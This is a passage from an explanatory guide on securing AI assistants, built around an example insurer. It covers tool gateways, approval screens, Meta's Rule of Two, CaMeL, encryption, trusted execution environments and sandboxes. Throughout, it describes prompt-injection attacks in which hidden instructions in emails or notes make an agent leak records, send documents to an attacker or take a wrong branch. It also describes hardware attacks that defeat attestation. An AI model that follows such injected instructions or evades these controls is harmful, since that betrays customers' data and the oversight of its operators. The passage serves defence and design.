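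The protection is weaker for staff, who have access to more. If a claims handler may open 2,000 files, a hijacked assistant working for that handler can search all 2,000, much as EchoLeak could reach any data the victim's Copilot could. The insurer can reduce this exposure by limiting the assistant to the claim the handler has open. It also needs to correct old mistakes in its permissions. If someone once shared a folder of medical reports with the whole company, any employee's assistant will be able to search it.

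People can email about a claim without signing in, so the insurer could let the assistant add an email to the claim it mentions, but not read anything from that claim until the customer signs in.

### Borrowing the user's authority

Many assistants use one powerful account for everybody, which makes them confused deputies. With delegated access, the assistant instead gets limited authority from the person it is working for.

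In a design OpenAI describes, the company's identity system issues a token when a user starts a task. The token names the user, the agent and the purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each valid for one system and one kind of action. Like other secrets, the credentials stay out of the text the model reads.

Suppose a customer asks the insurer's assistant about a leaking roof. The software obtains a credential that lets it read only that customer's claim for ten minutes. If hidden instructions make the model request someone else's claim, the claims database rejects the request, even if a programming error in the search tool lets it through.

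The assistant shouldn't inherit all of the user's permissions. A finance manager may have authority to transfer $50,000, but an assistant that summarises the manager's email doesn't need that authority. The assistant's credential should cover only actions that the user may take and the task requires. An overnight job has no user whose permissions it can use, so it needs its own identity with narrow permissions. The company should record the agent's identity separately from the user's, so that investigators can tell which one acted.

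### A gateway for every tool call

A tool gateway is a program that receives every tool call from the model and decides whether to run it. Suppose the insurer's assistant calls the payment tool to pay $480 on a storm-damage claim. The gateway checks that the tool is on the company's register, that this assistant may use it for this task, and that the call contains a valid claim number. It then looks up the claim to confirm that an employee has approved it, and that the amount and bank account match. If the payment is within the limits and needs no further approval, the gateway runs the tool and records the result.

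The assistant could bypass the gateway if it had another route to the payment system, so the network has to block other routes. OpenAI also recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The insurer's payment system should therefore enforce the maximum payment itself, in case the gateway fails.

Organisations need to keep the register up to date because tools change. A connector that can only read files today may gain the ability to delete them in an update, so the gateway should block new actions until somebody has reviewed them. Reviewers also need to consider how tools combine, because an assistant that can read private records with one tool and send messages with another can leak data.

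A gateway that examines calls one at a time can still miss an attack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, but the file's contents came from the invoice rows instead of the summary totals.

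A monitor built by Hossain and colleagues caught 89.2% of 120 actions that would have broken the user's instructions. When they used it to block one agent's actions, the share of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The remaining 5% is a reason to limit what each tool can do as well.

### Narrow tools with fixed parameters

The insurer can remove many choices from the model by replacing general tools with specific ones.

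| Broad tool | Narrow replacement | What a hijacked assistant can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Run any database query | Show the status of the signed-in customer's claim | Misreport that customer's own claim |
| Pay up to $500 into any account | Pay an approved claim, using the amount and account in the claims system | Pay a genuine claim too early |
| Send any email | Send one of 12 standard letters to the address on file | Send the wrong letter |

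An attacker who controls the narrow payment tool can't choose who gets the money. The insurer has to spend programming time building such tools, and staff have to handle requests that no tool covers.

### Limits on value and rate

Some false payments may still get through, for instance if a fraudster with a genuine policy tricks an employee into approving the claim. A thousand false payments of $500 would cost the insurer $500,000. Capping the assistant's total payments at $10,000 a day would limit the daily loss to that amount. If a hijacked assistant made a $480 payment every ten seconds, the cap would stop it after 20 payments, in a little over three minutes.

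The cap resets each day, so a fraud that nobody notices for 30 days could still cost $300,000. The software should therefore alert someone when payments reach the cap. It also has to count payments still in progress. Otherwise, an attacker could send hundreds of requests at once, and each would pass the check before the total changed.

Like the cap on model spending, a payment cap can delay honest customers. Suppose the assistant normally makes 15 payments a day averaging $300. That totals $4,500, well under the $10,000 cap. If a hailstorm left 100 customers due $300 each on the same day, the assistant could pay only 33 of them, and the other 67 would have to wait for staff. Also limiting automatic payments to one per claim and one per bank account would make it harder for an attacker to use up the cap on purpose, because the attacker would need 20 approved claims and 20 accounts.

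Rate limits work for reading too. If a claims handler normally opens 40 files a day, a limit of 100 would rarely interrupt their work, but it would stop a hijacked assistant from copying all 2,000 files in one day.

### Why people approve dangerous actions

Many companies have the assistant ask a person for approval before it takes an irreversible action, such as sending money or deleting records. This often fails because people stop reading the requests.

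Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

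The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also defending its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check. But other researchers have found the same habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

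Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It isn't affected by fatigue, and it's a sensible way to reduce the number of prompts. But because it misses 11%, it shouldn't be the only barrier in front of an irreversible action, especially if an attacker can try repeatedly. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Asking less often and more clearly

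People do read some approval requests. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. A plan gives them a meaningful decision, and there are far fewer plans than commands.

Hossain and colleagues tested what an approval screen should show. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. When the screen showed only a short description of the next action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. With the best screen, which contained the same facts as the log but stated the combined consequence in one place, people approved 24.2%.

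Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence gave an adjusted gain of 7.9 percentage points over the full log, which could be due to chance (95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening). The better-informed reviewers were also slightly more likely to reject harmless requests.

Hossain and colleagues recommend that a screen quote the user's original instruction, show the exact action, state its overall effect and link to the evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that the screen should show whether the action can be undone. For the insurer, a useful screen might show that the assistant is about to pay $480 into an account that someone added by email that morning, that the customer previously used a different account, and that the bank can't recall the transfer. The software should fill in these details from its records, because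 a hijacked model could describe the payment misleadingly.

The median decision on such a screen took 33 seconds in the study, so an employee would need more than nine hours to review 1,000 requests, but only 11 minutes for 20. The insurer should therefore let code handle routine payments and require approval only for actions like changing a bank account or exporting records in bulk. Staff can also set lasting rules, such as allowing email only to company addresses. Participants in the *Options, Not Clicks* study granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often when the interface offered suitable choices.

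Even the best screen in the experiment let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The daily payment cap should still apply after a person has clicked "approve".

### Meta's Rule of Two

Approvals and limits contain the damage after a model has read an attacker's text. Another approach is to keep that text away from powerful tools.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for this. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

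- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input;
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but also covers attacks that change something without stealing data. In Meta's example, a travel assistant searches the web (A) and knows the user's private details (B), so C is restricted. The assistant must get the user's confirmation before booking anything, and it can't visit web addresses it has made up. A research agent that browses freely (A and C) should run in a separate browser with no access to the user's accounts. An agent's properties can also change partway through a task, for example if its internet access is turned off before it opens internal files.

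The example insurer's assistant has all three properties because it reads strangers' emails, searches customers' records and makes payments. Under Meta's rule, the insurer must either have it supervised, by a person or another reliable check, or split the work between separate sessions.

The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, but it leaves some attacks possible. A planted instruction can still make an agent with properties A and B give its user false information. The rule also allows an agent to keep all three properties if a human approves its actions, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't prevent an agent from making a serious mistake by itself.

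### Patterns that separate reading from acting

A stricter approach is to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that move towards this goal by restricting what the agent can do.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still achieve |
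|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | The wrong action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading outside data | False content in a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
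| Two models | One model has tools, and another reads untrusted text | A false value, such as the wrong email address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs on the untrusted data | False content passing through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | A misleading database query |

These patterns suit different jobs. A customer service chatbot that only directs people to the right page can use an action selector. The insurer's assistant has to understand what a stranger wrote about a damaged roof, so it needs a way to read untrusted text safely.

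In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into a privileged model, which takes the user's instructions and can call tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model receives only a label for the quarantined model's answer, such as "email summary 1", and never its text. Ordinary software inserts the text when it runs a tool or shows the result to the user.

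For the insurer, the quarantined model could extract the policy number, the date of the storm and the amount claimed from an email. An instruction in the email to search other customers' records would have no effect, because the model reading it can't search. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also shows formally that when the plan is fixed, an injection can't add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong.

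An attacker can steal a document just by getting the quarantined model to return a wrong answer. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address is in some meeting notes. If the attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model that reads them may return the attacker's address. The privileged model then follows its original plan and sends the document there.

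### One task through CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 and designed CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") to fix it. CaMeL keeps the two models and adds tags that record where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

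1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the address and send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and fetches the email. It tags the contents as untrusted.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which must return an email address and nothing else.
4. The interpreter tags that address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
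5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the company's policy, which permits messages only to trusted recipients. If it doesn't recognise the address, it blocks the message or asks the user.

Hidden instructions in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the email. They can change the address, but the policy check in step 5 is meant to catch this. An attacker can still affect anything the policy doesn't cover. If the user had asked for a summary of the email, the sender could have made the summary false.

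Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about expecting ordinary users to do this. If the assistant often asks users to approve unfamiliar addresses, they may start doing so without checking.

### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

CaMeL's inventors wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. Independent tests in 2026 support the claim about security, but in many of them CaMeL left a lot of tasks unfinished.

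In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted the benchmark for teams of agents and tested five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. The test used a fixed set of attacks, so it may overstate GPT-5.5's resistance.

On a separate set of professional tasks, the same researchers found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, perhaps because they are better at writing a complete plan in advance.

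Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any data policies, which greatly reduce the number of tasks it completes. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), four recent models completed 13 to 17 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies and only 4 to 6 with them. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halved the number of banking tasks completed. The policies are CaMeL's defence against the false-address attack, so a company that turns them off to get more work done is left with roughly the protection of the older two-model pattern.

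Low attack rates can also be misleading. In an adapted test for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own design completed 59. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined individual runs with another model and found that much of CaMeL's protection came from runs in which the user's task also failed. The model often fetched the data and then stopped before finishing. Both papers promote competing designs, and neither ran CaMeL in its original setup, so their figures may understate what it can do. A buyer should still ask how many attacks a product stopped while completing the user's task.

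### Later work on CaMeL's gaps

CaMeL protects a single agent, but companies increasingly use several that pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own CaMeL system and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent did not follow it, but pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

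The researchers fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately and using software to keep the tags attached. No attack in their benchmark succeeded after the change, which lowered the share of tasks completed by only a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

CaMeL tags a variable when a line of the program changes it, but a line that doesn't run can also reveal information. Garby and colleagues wrote a program in which a skipped line reveals whether a bank balance is above a certain amount, but no tag marks the result as secret. They also found that an attacker could learn one bit of a secret from whether the policy blocked an attempt. Because CaMeL retries failed programs, the attacker could repeat this until they had the whole secret.

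Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance, with branches for whatever the screen might show. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add new steps but could trick the agent into taking the wrong planned branch. In one attack, the agent clicked on an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice, because the plan included closing such notices.

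### Whether tight permissions defeat the purpose

People want agents because they can handle tasks nobody planned for, and all these restrictions limit that ability. An assistant that can only choose from 12 letters isn't much more useful than a web form. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and CaMeL's test results show how much work can go unfinished.

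Heavy restrictions can also make a company less safe. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work may push employees towards tools with less oversight. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto switched to automated checks because repeated prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether.

The objection is strongest for general-purpose agents, such as those that write software. But some of the lost usefulness comes from particular designs and may shrink. Garby and colleagues built an agent with mathematically proven data tracking. Its checks were always on, yet it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Reliable limits can also give an agent more freedom, because it doesn't need a person's approval for an action that code has already made safe.

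The objection is much weaker for an assistant with a narrow job. Suppose the narrow tools can handle 49,900 of the insurer's 50,000 daily requests, because these are about the customer's own claim or routine payments. The other 100 go to staff, who spend ten minutes on each, or about 17 hours a day. The insurer would need two or three employees for this work, which is a modest expense for keeping 399,999 records out of reach of any one customer's session.

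If the insurer wants to automate more of those 100 requests, it can add one tool at a time, based on what customers often ask for. OpenAI recommends expanding an agent's abilities as evidence grows that its limits work, and prefers temporary permissions to permanent ones. The insurer might let the assistant change customers' postal addresses for a month, with a notice sent to the old address each time, and keep the tool only if the month's records show no abuse.

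## What encryption protects and what it does not

Permissions can limit the example insurer's assistant to one claim at a time, but a thief could bypass the assistant and copy customers' records from a stolen backup, a network connection or the provider's servers. Encryption protects those records by scrambling them so that only someone with the right key can read them. However, a model normally needs readable text, so some system has to decrypt a record before the assistant can use it. Encryption therefore doesn't stop a hijacked assistant from revealing anything it is allowed to read.

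### Where a record is readable

Suppose a customer signs in and asks when the insurer will pay for a damaged roof. The search tool fetches the customer's record, and the insurer sends it to a hosted model as part of the prompt, the text the model receives.

| Where the record is | State | Who could read it there |
|---|---|---|
| Disks and backups of the claims database | Encrypted | Someone who also has the key |
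| The insurer's claims software and search tool | Readable | The insurer's administrators, or an attacker who controls the machine |
| The connection to the provider | Encrypted | Only the two ends |
| The provider's servers, while the filters and model run | Usually readable | Administrators at the provider or its cloud company |
| The connections that carry the answer back | Encrypted | Only the two ends of each |
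| The customer's screen | Readable | Anyone using the customer's device |
| Stored prompts and logs | Encrypted on disk | Staff and programs with permission to open them |

Encryption in storage stops someone who steals a disk or a backup from reading the data. It doesn't stop someone who signs in with a stolen password, because the database decrypts records for anyone who signs in as an authorised user. Encryption in transit, usually with a protocol called TLS, stops someone listening on the network from reading the data. Companies have used both for years, but the prompt still sits in memory as plain text while the model processes it, as *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) points out. Encryption in use keeps that memory encrypted, so whoever operates the machine can't read it. It needs special hardware, and few AI services offer it yet.

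If hidden instructions in a claim email get the assistant to put a customer's address into a link, all three kinds of encryption can work perfectly and the address will still leak. Attackers can use encryption too, as Adversa AI did to hide instructions from Grok's filters.

### Hiding values the model doesn't need

The insurer's assistant needs the information that a storm damaged the roof, but not the customer's bank account number. With field encryption, the insurer encrypts that one value under a separate key. The search tool doesn't have the key, so it returns scrambled characters instead of the number.

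Tokenisation replaces a value with a stand-in called a token, and a separate service records which token belongs to which value. These tokens are unrelated to the fragments of text, also called tokens, that a language model reads. Anyone who steals the key to an encrypted field can decrypt every copy of that field in private. But to recover the value behind a token, a thief has to send a request to the service, which can check, limit or reject requests.

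The service should choose tokens at random. If it calculates them from eight-digit account numbers with a formula that an attacker can also run, the attacker can try all 100 million numbers. At a million tries a second, this takes less than two minutes.

For the example insurer, a payment would work like this:

1. The customer enters an account number on a form that goes straight to the payment service. The service stores the number and returns a random token.
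2. The insurer saves the token in the customer's claim record.
3. The assistant reads the record and asks the payment tool to pay that claim to that token.
4. The payment service checks that an employee has approved the claim and that the token belongs to it.
5. The service looks up the account number, sends the money and tells the assistant only that the payment has gone through.

A hijacked assistant can leak the token, but an outsider can't turn it into an account number. The token still works inside the insurer's systems, so without the check in step 4, an attacker could register a bank account and have the assistant attach that account's token to somebody else's claim.

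Customers will also type account numbers into emails. Suppose 1,000 of the insurer's 50,000 daily messages contain one, and software replaces 98% of those numbers with tokens before the model reads the text. The model would still receive 20 account numbers a day, or 7,300 a year.

Encryption works for values the model only has to pass along, but an assistant summarising a medical report for an injury claim needs to read the report. The insurer can remove the patient's name, but the injuries and dates may still identify the person.

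### Who holds the keys, and for how long

A cloud company that encrypts stored data usually controls the keys as well, so an intruder may be able to get both, or a court may be able to order the company to hand them over. A customer that holds its own keys can cut off access to the stored data. Anthropic announced such an arrangement for businesses in September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report, customers keep the data in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and traffic.

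If the insurer holds the encryption key, losing the key means losing the data, and an attacker who takes over the insurer's key system could lock the insurer out. Holding the key also doesn't protect prompts during processing, because the model needs the readable text.

The insurer can reduce some of these risks by attaching a policy to the key. For example, its key system might release the key for medical reports only to the claims software, and only while an employee has the relevant claim open. An intruder who copied the whole database would have to satisfy that policy to read each report.

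Short retention protects data more simply, because nobody can steal a deleted prompt. If the insurer sends 50,000 requests a day, a provider that keeps prompts for 30 days holds 1.5 million of them at any time, while one that keeps them for seven days holds 350,000. OpenAI offers some business customers zero data retention, under which it keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. The insurer's own copies also need a deletion date, although it will want to keep some logs for investigating attacks.

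### Trusted execution environments

Customers normally have to trust a provider's promise that nobody looks at their prompts. A trusted execution environment gives them some evidence that the provider is keeping that promise. It is hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and can prove which code is running on it.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current system of this kind, which combines an Intel processor with Nvidia's B200 chips. The Intel processor runs the AI service in a virtual machine, a computer created in software that shares the physical machine's hardware. It encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the server's main operating system never has. Nvidia's chips, which run the model, extend this protection to their own memory and the connections between chips. The model still works on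 readable text inside the protected area, but the server's operator shouldn't be able to see that text.

The proof is called remote attestation. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how a customer can use it:

1. The provider publishes its software, along with a fingerprint of the finished program. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
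2. When the protected machine starts, the hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result. The signature can be traced back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the published fingerprint.
4. If they match, the customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only code inside the protected machine can read it.
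5. The protected machine decrypts the prompt, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer. Public logs can keep the signed measurements so that auditors can check later what was running.

OpenAI began testing such a service, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers on November 25, 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). OpenAI hasn't published a price. The Canadian company Cohere has offered similar protection in its Model Vault since September.

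Attestation can show that a particular program is running, but the program may still have a bug that leaks prompts. Cohere therefore plans to publish all the software that serves its models, so independent auditors can check whether it logs or exports data. A customer who skips step 3 gets no proof and has to trust the provider.

A company can also make attestation a condition for releasing a key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the key protecting a machine's memory is temporary, but a service that restarts or moves between machines needs a lasting key for its stored data. A key system can hold the lasting key and release it only to a machine that proves it is running the approved code.

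### The slowdown on AI hardware

The protection slows models only slightly if the software is set up for it. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same B200 machine with the protection on and off. With it on, a well-configured system processed about 1–3% less text in a given time, while standard software processed 30–40% less. A company that needs 100 chips without the protection would need about 103 with a 3% loss and 154 with a 35% loss. Training a model on eight chips was 10–13% slower with the protection on.

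The chips calculate almost as fast as before. The delay comes from sending instructions from the processor to the Nvidia chip, which takes about 12 microseconds longer per instruction. In one test, each step of writing text required about 185 instructions, which added 2.28 milliseconds. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay.

Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, and they didn't test whether the protection holds. But their speed figures fit earlier work on older chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100, and *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the loss on the newer H200 shrinks as requests get longer and the chip handles more of them at once.

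### Physical attacks

The protection is meant to work even against the company that runs the servers, but researchers have broken it several times by tampering with the memory. In 2025, a team from KU Leuven demonstrated an attack called Battering RAM, in which a small device on the memory connection defeats Intel's and AMD's protections on servers with the older DDR4 memory.

*TEE.fail*, published that October, extended such attacks to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The team built its device for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They needed physical access to the server and had to modify its operating system. Intel's memory encryption produces the same scrambled output when the same data is written to the same place, so the team could match patterns and work out a secret key. With that key they could sign false attestations. They ran AI software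 without protection while customers' checks showed it running on protected Intel and Nvidia hardware.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), published in September, describes a cheaper attack. It uses a device that costs $159 in parts and takes minutes to install. After one visit to install it, an attacker who also controls the server's software can do the rest remotely. The device makes the memory ignore selected updates, so the processor reads old data. That data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date.

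On Intel's system, the researchers used this to read a protected machine's memory and to make a machine with a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one. De Meulemeester and colleagues say Intel's optional stronger mode wouldn't prevent the false attestation.

The manufacturers say their products don't promise protection against attacks like these. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update can't change the memory encryption on existing processors.

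That position is defensible for a product meant to keep out remote intruders, but it is hard to reconcile with advertising that even the cloud company can't see the data. KU Leuven (2025) lists data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server. A customer can reduce the risk by finding out where the machines are. Since TEE.fail, some services have started to verify that a protected machine is in a secure data centre, or to accept only processors on a list of known ones.

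### Attacks without touching the server

Other attacks need only control of the server's software, which a trusted execution environment is supposed to withstand. *Mior* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's system that can read and change protected memory or produce false attestations.

Another attack, TDXRay, recovers prompts without decrypting anything. Before a model processes a prompt, software looks up each piece of text in a table. *OTRO* (2026) explains that an attacker who controls the server can watch which parts of the table the software accesses and use them to reconstruct the prompt. The reconstructions were more than 90% similar to the originals. The demonstration used Intel hardware, but AMD's response, *TDXRay*, says the techniques are already known and out of scope for AMD's own product.

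Manufacturers do fix some flaws. After researchers at the German security institute CISPA found a way to take control of AMD's protected virtual machines under certain conditions, AMD released security updates. A customer should therefore ask how quickly a provider installs such updates.

The connection can also go to the wrong machine. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could make a customer verify a genuine server but send the data to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that they tried seven ways of tying the proof that a server is genuine to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The problem affected the system Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp.

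There is also a little evidence from real services. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, then disconnected three providers. Miller says that one was apparently Phala, which runs only on trusted execution environments. Providers of this kind carry 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's traffic, so one in three is more than their share of traffic would suggest, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern. The disconnection also does not show where a secret leaked, and it could have leaked before it reached the protected machine.

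In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) worry less about AI features that run entirely on a person's own device. The insurer, however, can't run a large model on every customer's phone. For such a company, a protected service is still better than an ordinary one, because a curious administrator would need an unfixed flaw or a device attached to the memory to read the data. That protection justifies an overhead of a few per cent, but not sending the model data it doesn't need.

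### Computing on encrypted data

With fully homomorphic encryption, customers would not have to trust the server's hardware with a readable prompt. The customer encrypts the prompt and keeps the key, the server computes on the encrypted prompt without decrypting it, and the customer decrypts the answer.

Running a model on encrypted data is slow. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes running a small language model this way on one Nvidia H100. A prompt of 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, took 366.4 seconds, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware. The 366.4 seconds covers a single pass through the model, and a model normally makes one pass for each token it writes. The example insurer would need 212 of these chips running day and night to complete one pass for each of its 50,000 daily requests.

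Encrypted data takes up much more space than unencrypted data. The method Fan and colleagues used can directly perform only simple operations such as addition and multiplication, so the software must approximate the other functions a language model needs with long chains of these operations. Each multiplication reduces the capacity for further calculation, and restoring that capacity is slow.

Adding chips does not always speed up calculations on encrypted data. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system, Cerium, divided the work in a way that ran slower on eight of Nvidia's RTX 5090 chips than on four, because the connections between the chips were too slow. *TurboFHE* introduces software that plans how to divide the work for each set of hardware. Companies can also split a calculation between several computers so that none has the whole prompt, but the computers must exchange large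 amounts of data, and privacy may depend on their owners not colluding.

Even if encrypted computing became fast, it wouldn't prevent prompt injection. The model would still process a malicious claim email and could follow its instructions, even though the server's operator couldn't read the email.

### Protecting an organisation's own model

An organisation that runs its own model can also encrypt the model's files. This achieves little for an unmodified open-weight model, because anyone can download the same one. Encryption is more useful if, for example, an insurer has trained the model further on past claims. That model may be able to repeat customers' details, and a thief with a copy could look for jailbreaks with no monitoring and no limit on attempts.

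The insurer should therefore encrypt these files and keep the key somewhere else. The server has to decrypt them to run the model, so an attacker who controls an ordinary server can copy them from memory. A trusted execution environment also protects the files in memory, and the key system can refuse to release the key to any other machine.

Loading a model into a protected chip takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured a speed of 3.5 gigabytes a second, against 51.6 without protection. At those speeds, a 140-gigabyte model would take 40 seconds to load instead of about three, but this delay occurs only when the machine starts.

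Encryption keeps the files secret, but the insurer also has to know that nobody has changed them. The insurer can record a fingerprint of the approved files, sign it, and have the server check the files against it before loading them. This is also worth doing for an open-weight model, to detect tampering with its refusals.

### Private prompts and the search for misuse

A provider will find it harder to catch attackers among its customers if it can't read their prompts. Filters can still run inside a protected machine, where the text is readable, but they can miss an attack split into requests that each look harmless.

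OpenAI's answer is Private Safety Processing, which it announced in August 2026. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an automated system looks for patterns across related requests, such as repeated attempts to get past the safeguards or coordination between accounts. OpenAI's staff receive a narrow signal about the type of activity and never see the prompts or answers. The content stays on the customer's systems, or with OpenAI under a key that the customer controls.

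Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks the design is feasible but hard to verify. Gogia points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores something, so customers should ask what the provider keeps, even under zero retention. In August, Gogia contrasted OpenAI's approach with that of Anthropic, which wanted enough content to investigate a case itself. Anthropic's September arrangement is closer to OpenAI's, since its automated monitoring sends findings to the customer without an employee having to read the content.

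Both designs give customers more privacy but make investigations harder. A provider probably could not have discovered from a short signal that most of the people on a group of dating apps were AI characters. Honest customers also have more work. If someone hijacks the insurer's assistant and the provider sends an alert, the insurer has to find the conversation in its own records, and it may have to share those records with the provider to appeal against a suspension. If the insurer has chosen zero retention and deletes its own copies after a day, an attack discovered a week later may be impossible to reconstruct.

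## Isolating the assistant and choosing where it runs

Suppose the example insurer lets its assistant write and run small programs, perhaps to check the arithmetic in a roofer's estimate. The tool gateway can approve the call, but it can't predict everything the program will do. If the program runs directly on one of the insurer's servers, it can reach that server's files, network connections, stored credentials and running services, as Docker's *How to Secure AI Agents* warns. The insurer should run it somewhere that holds no sensitive data or credentials.

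A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network connections the software inside it can use. A common type, the container, separates programs that share one operating system, so a flaw in that system can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system and is harder to escape but slower to start. The insurer should also sandbox the program that opens claimants' attachments, because a malicious PDF can attack the software that reads it.

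### Keep credentials outside

A sandbox shouldn't contain standing credentials, meaning passwords or keys that stay valid between tasks. Anthropic points out that if credentials never enter the sandbox, no one can steal them from it, including a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected route. If the program needs a claim record, it sends a request to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that adds the credential and passes the request on.

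Leftover credentials often defeat this. NHIMG, a site about credentials for software, warns about long-running sandboxes that share credentials between agents. Some cloud machines also supply a credential to any program that requests one, so the insurer has to block these requests from inside the sandbox. Even when there is no credential to steal, a hijacked program can send requests through the proxy, so the proxy has to apply the same limits as the tool gateway.

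### Let it read data but not change it

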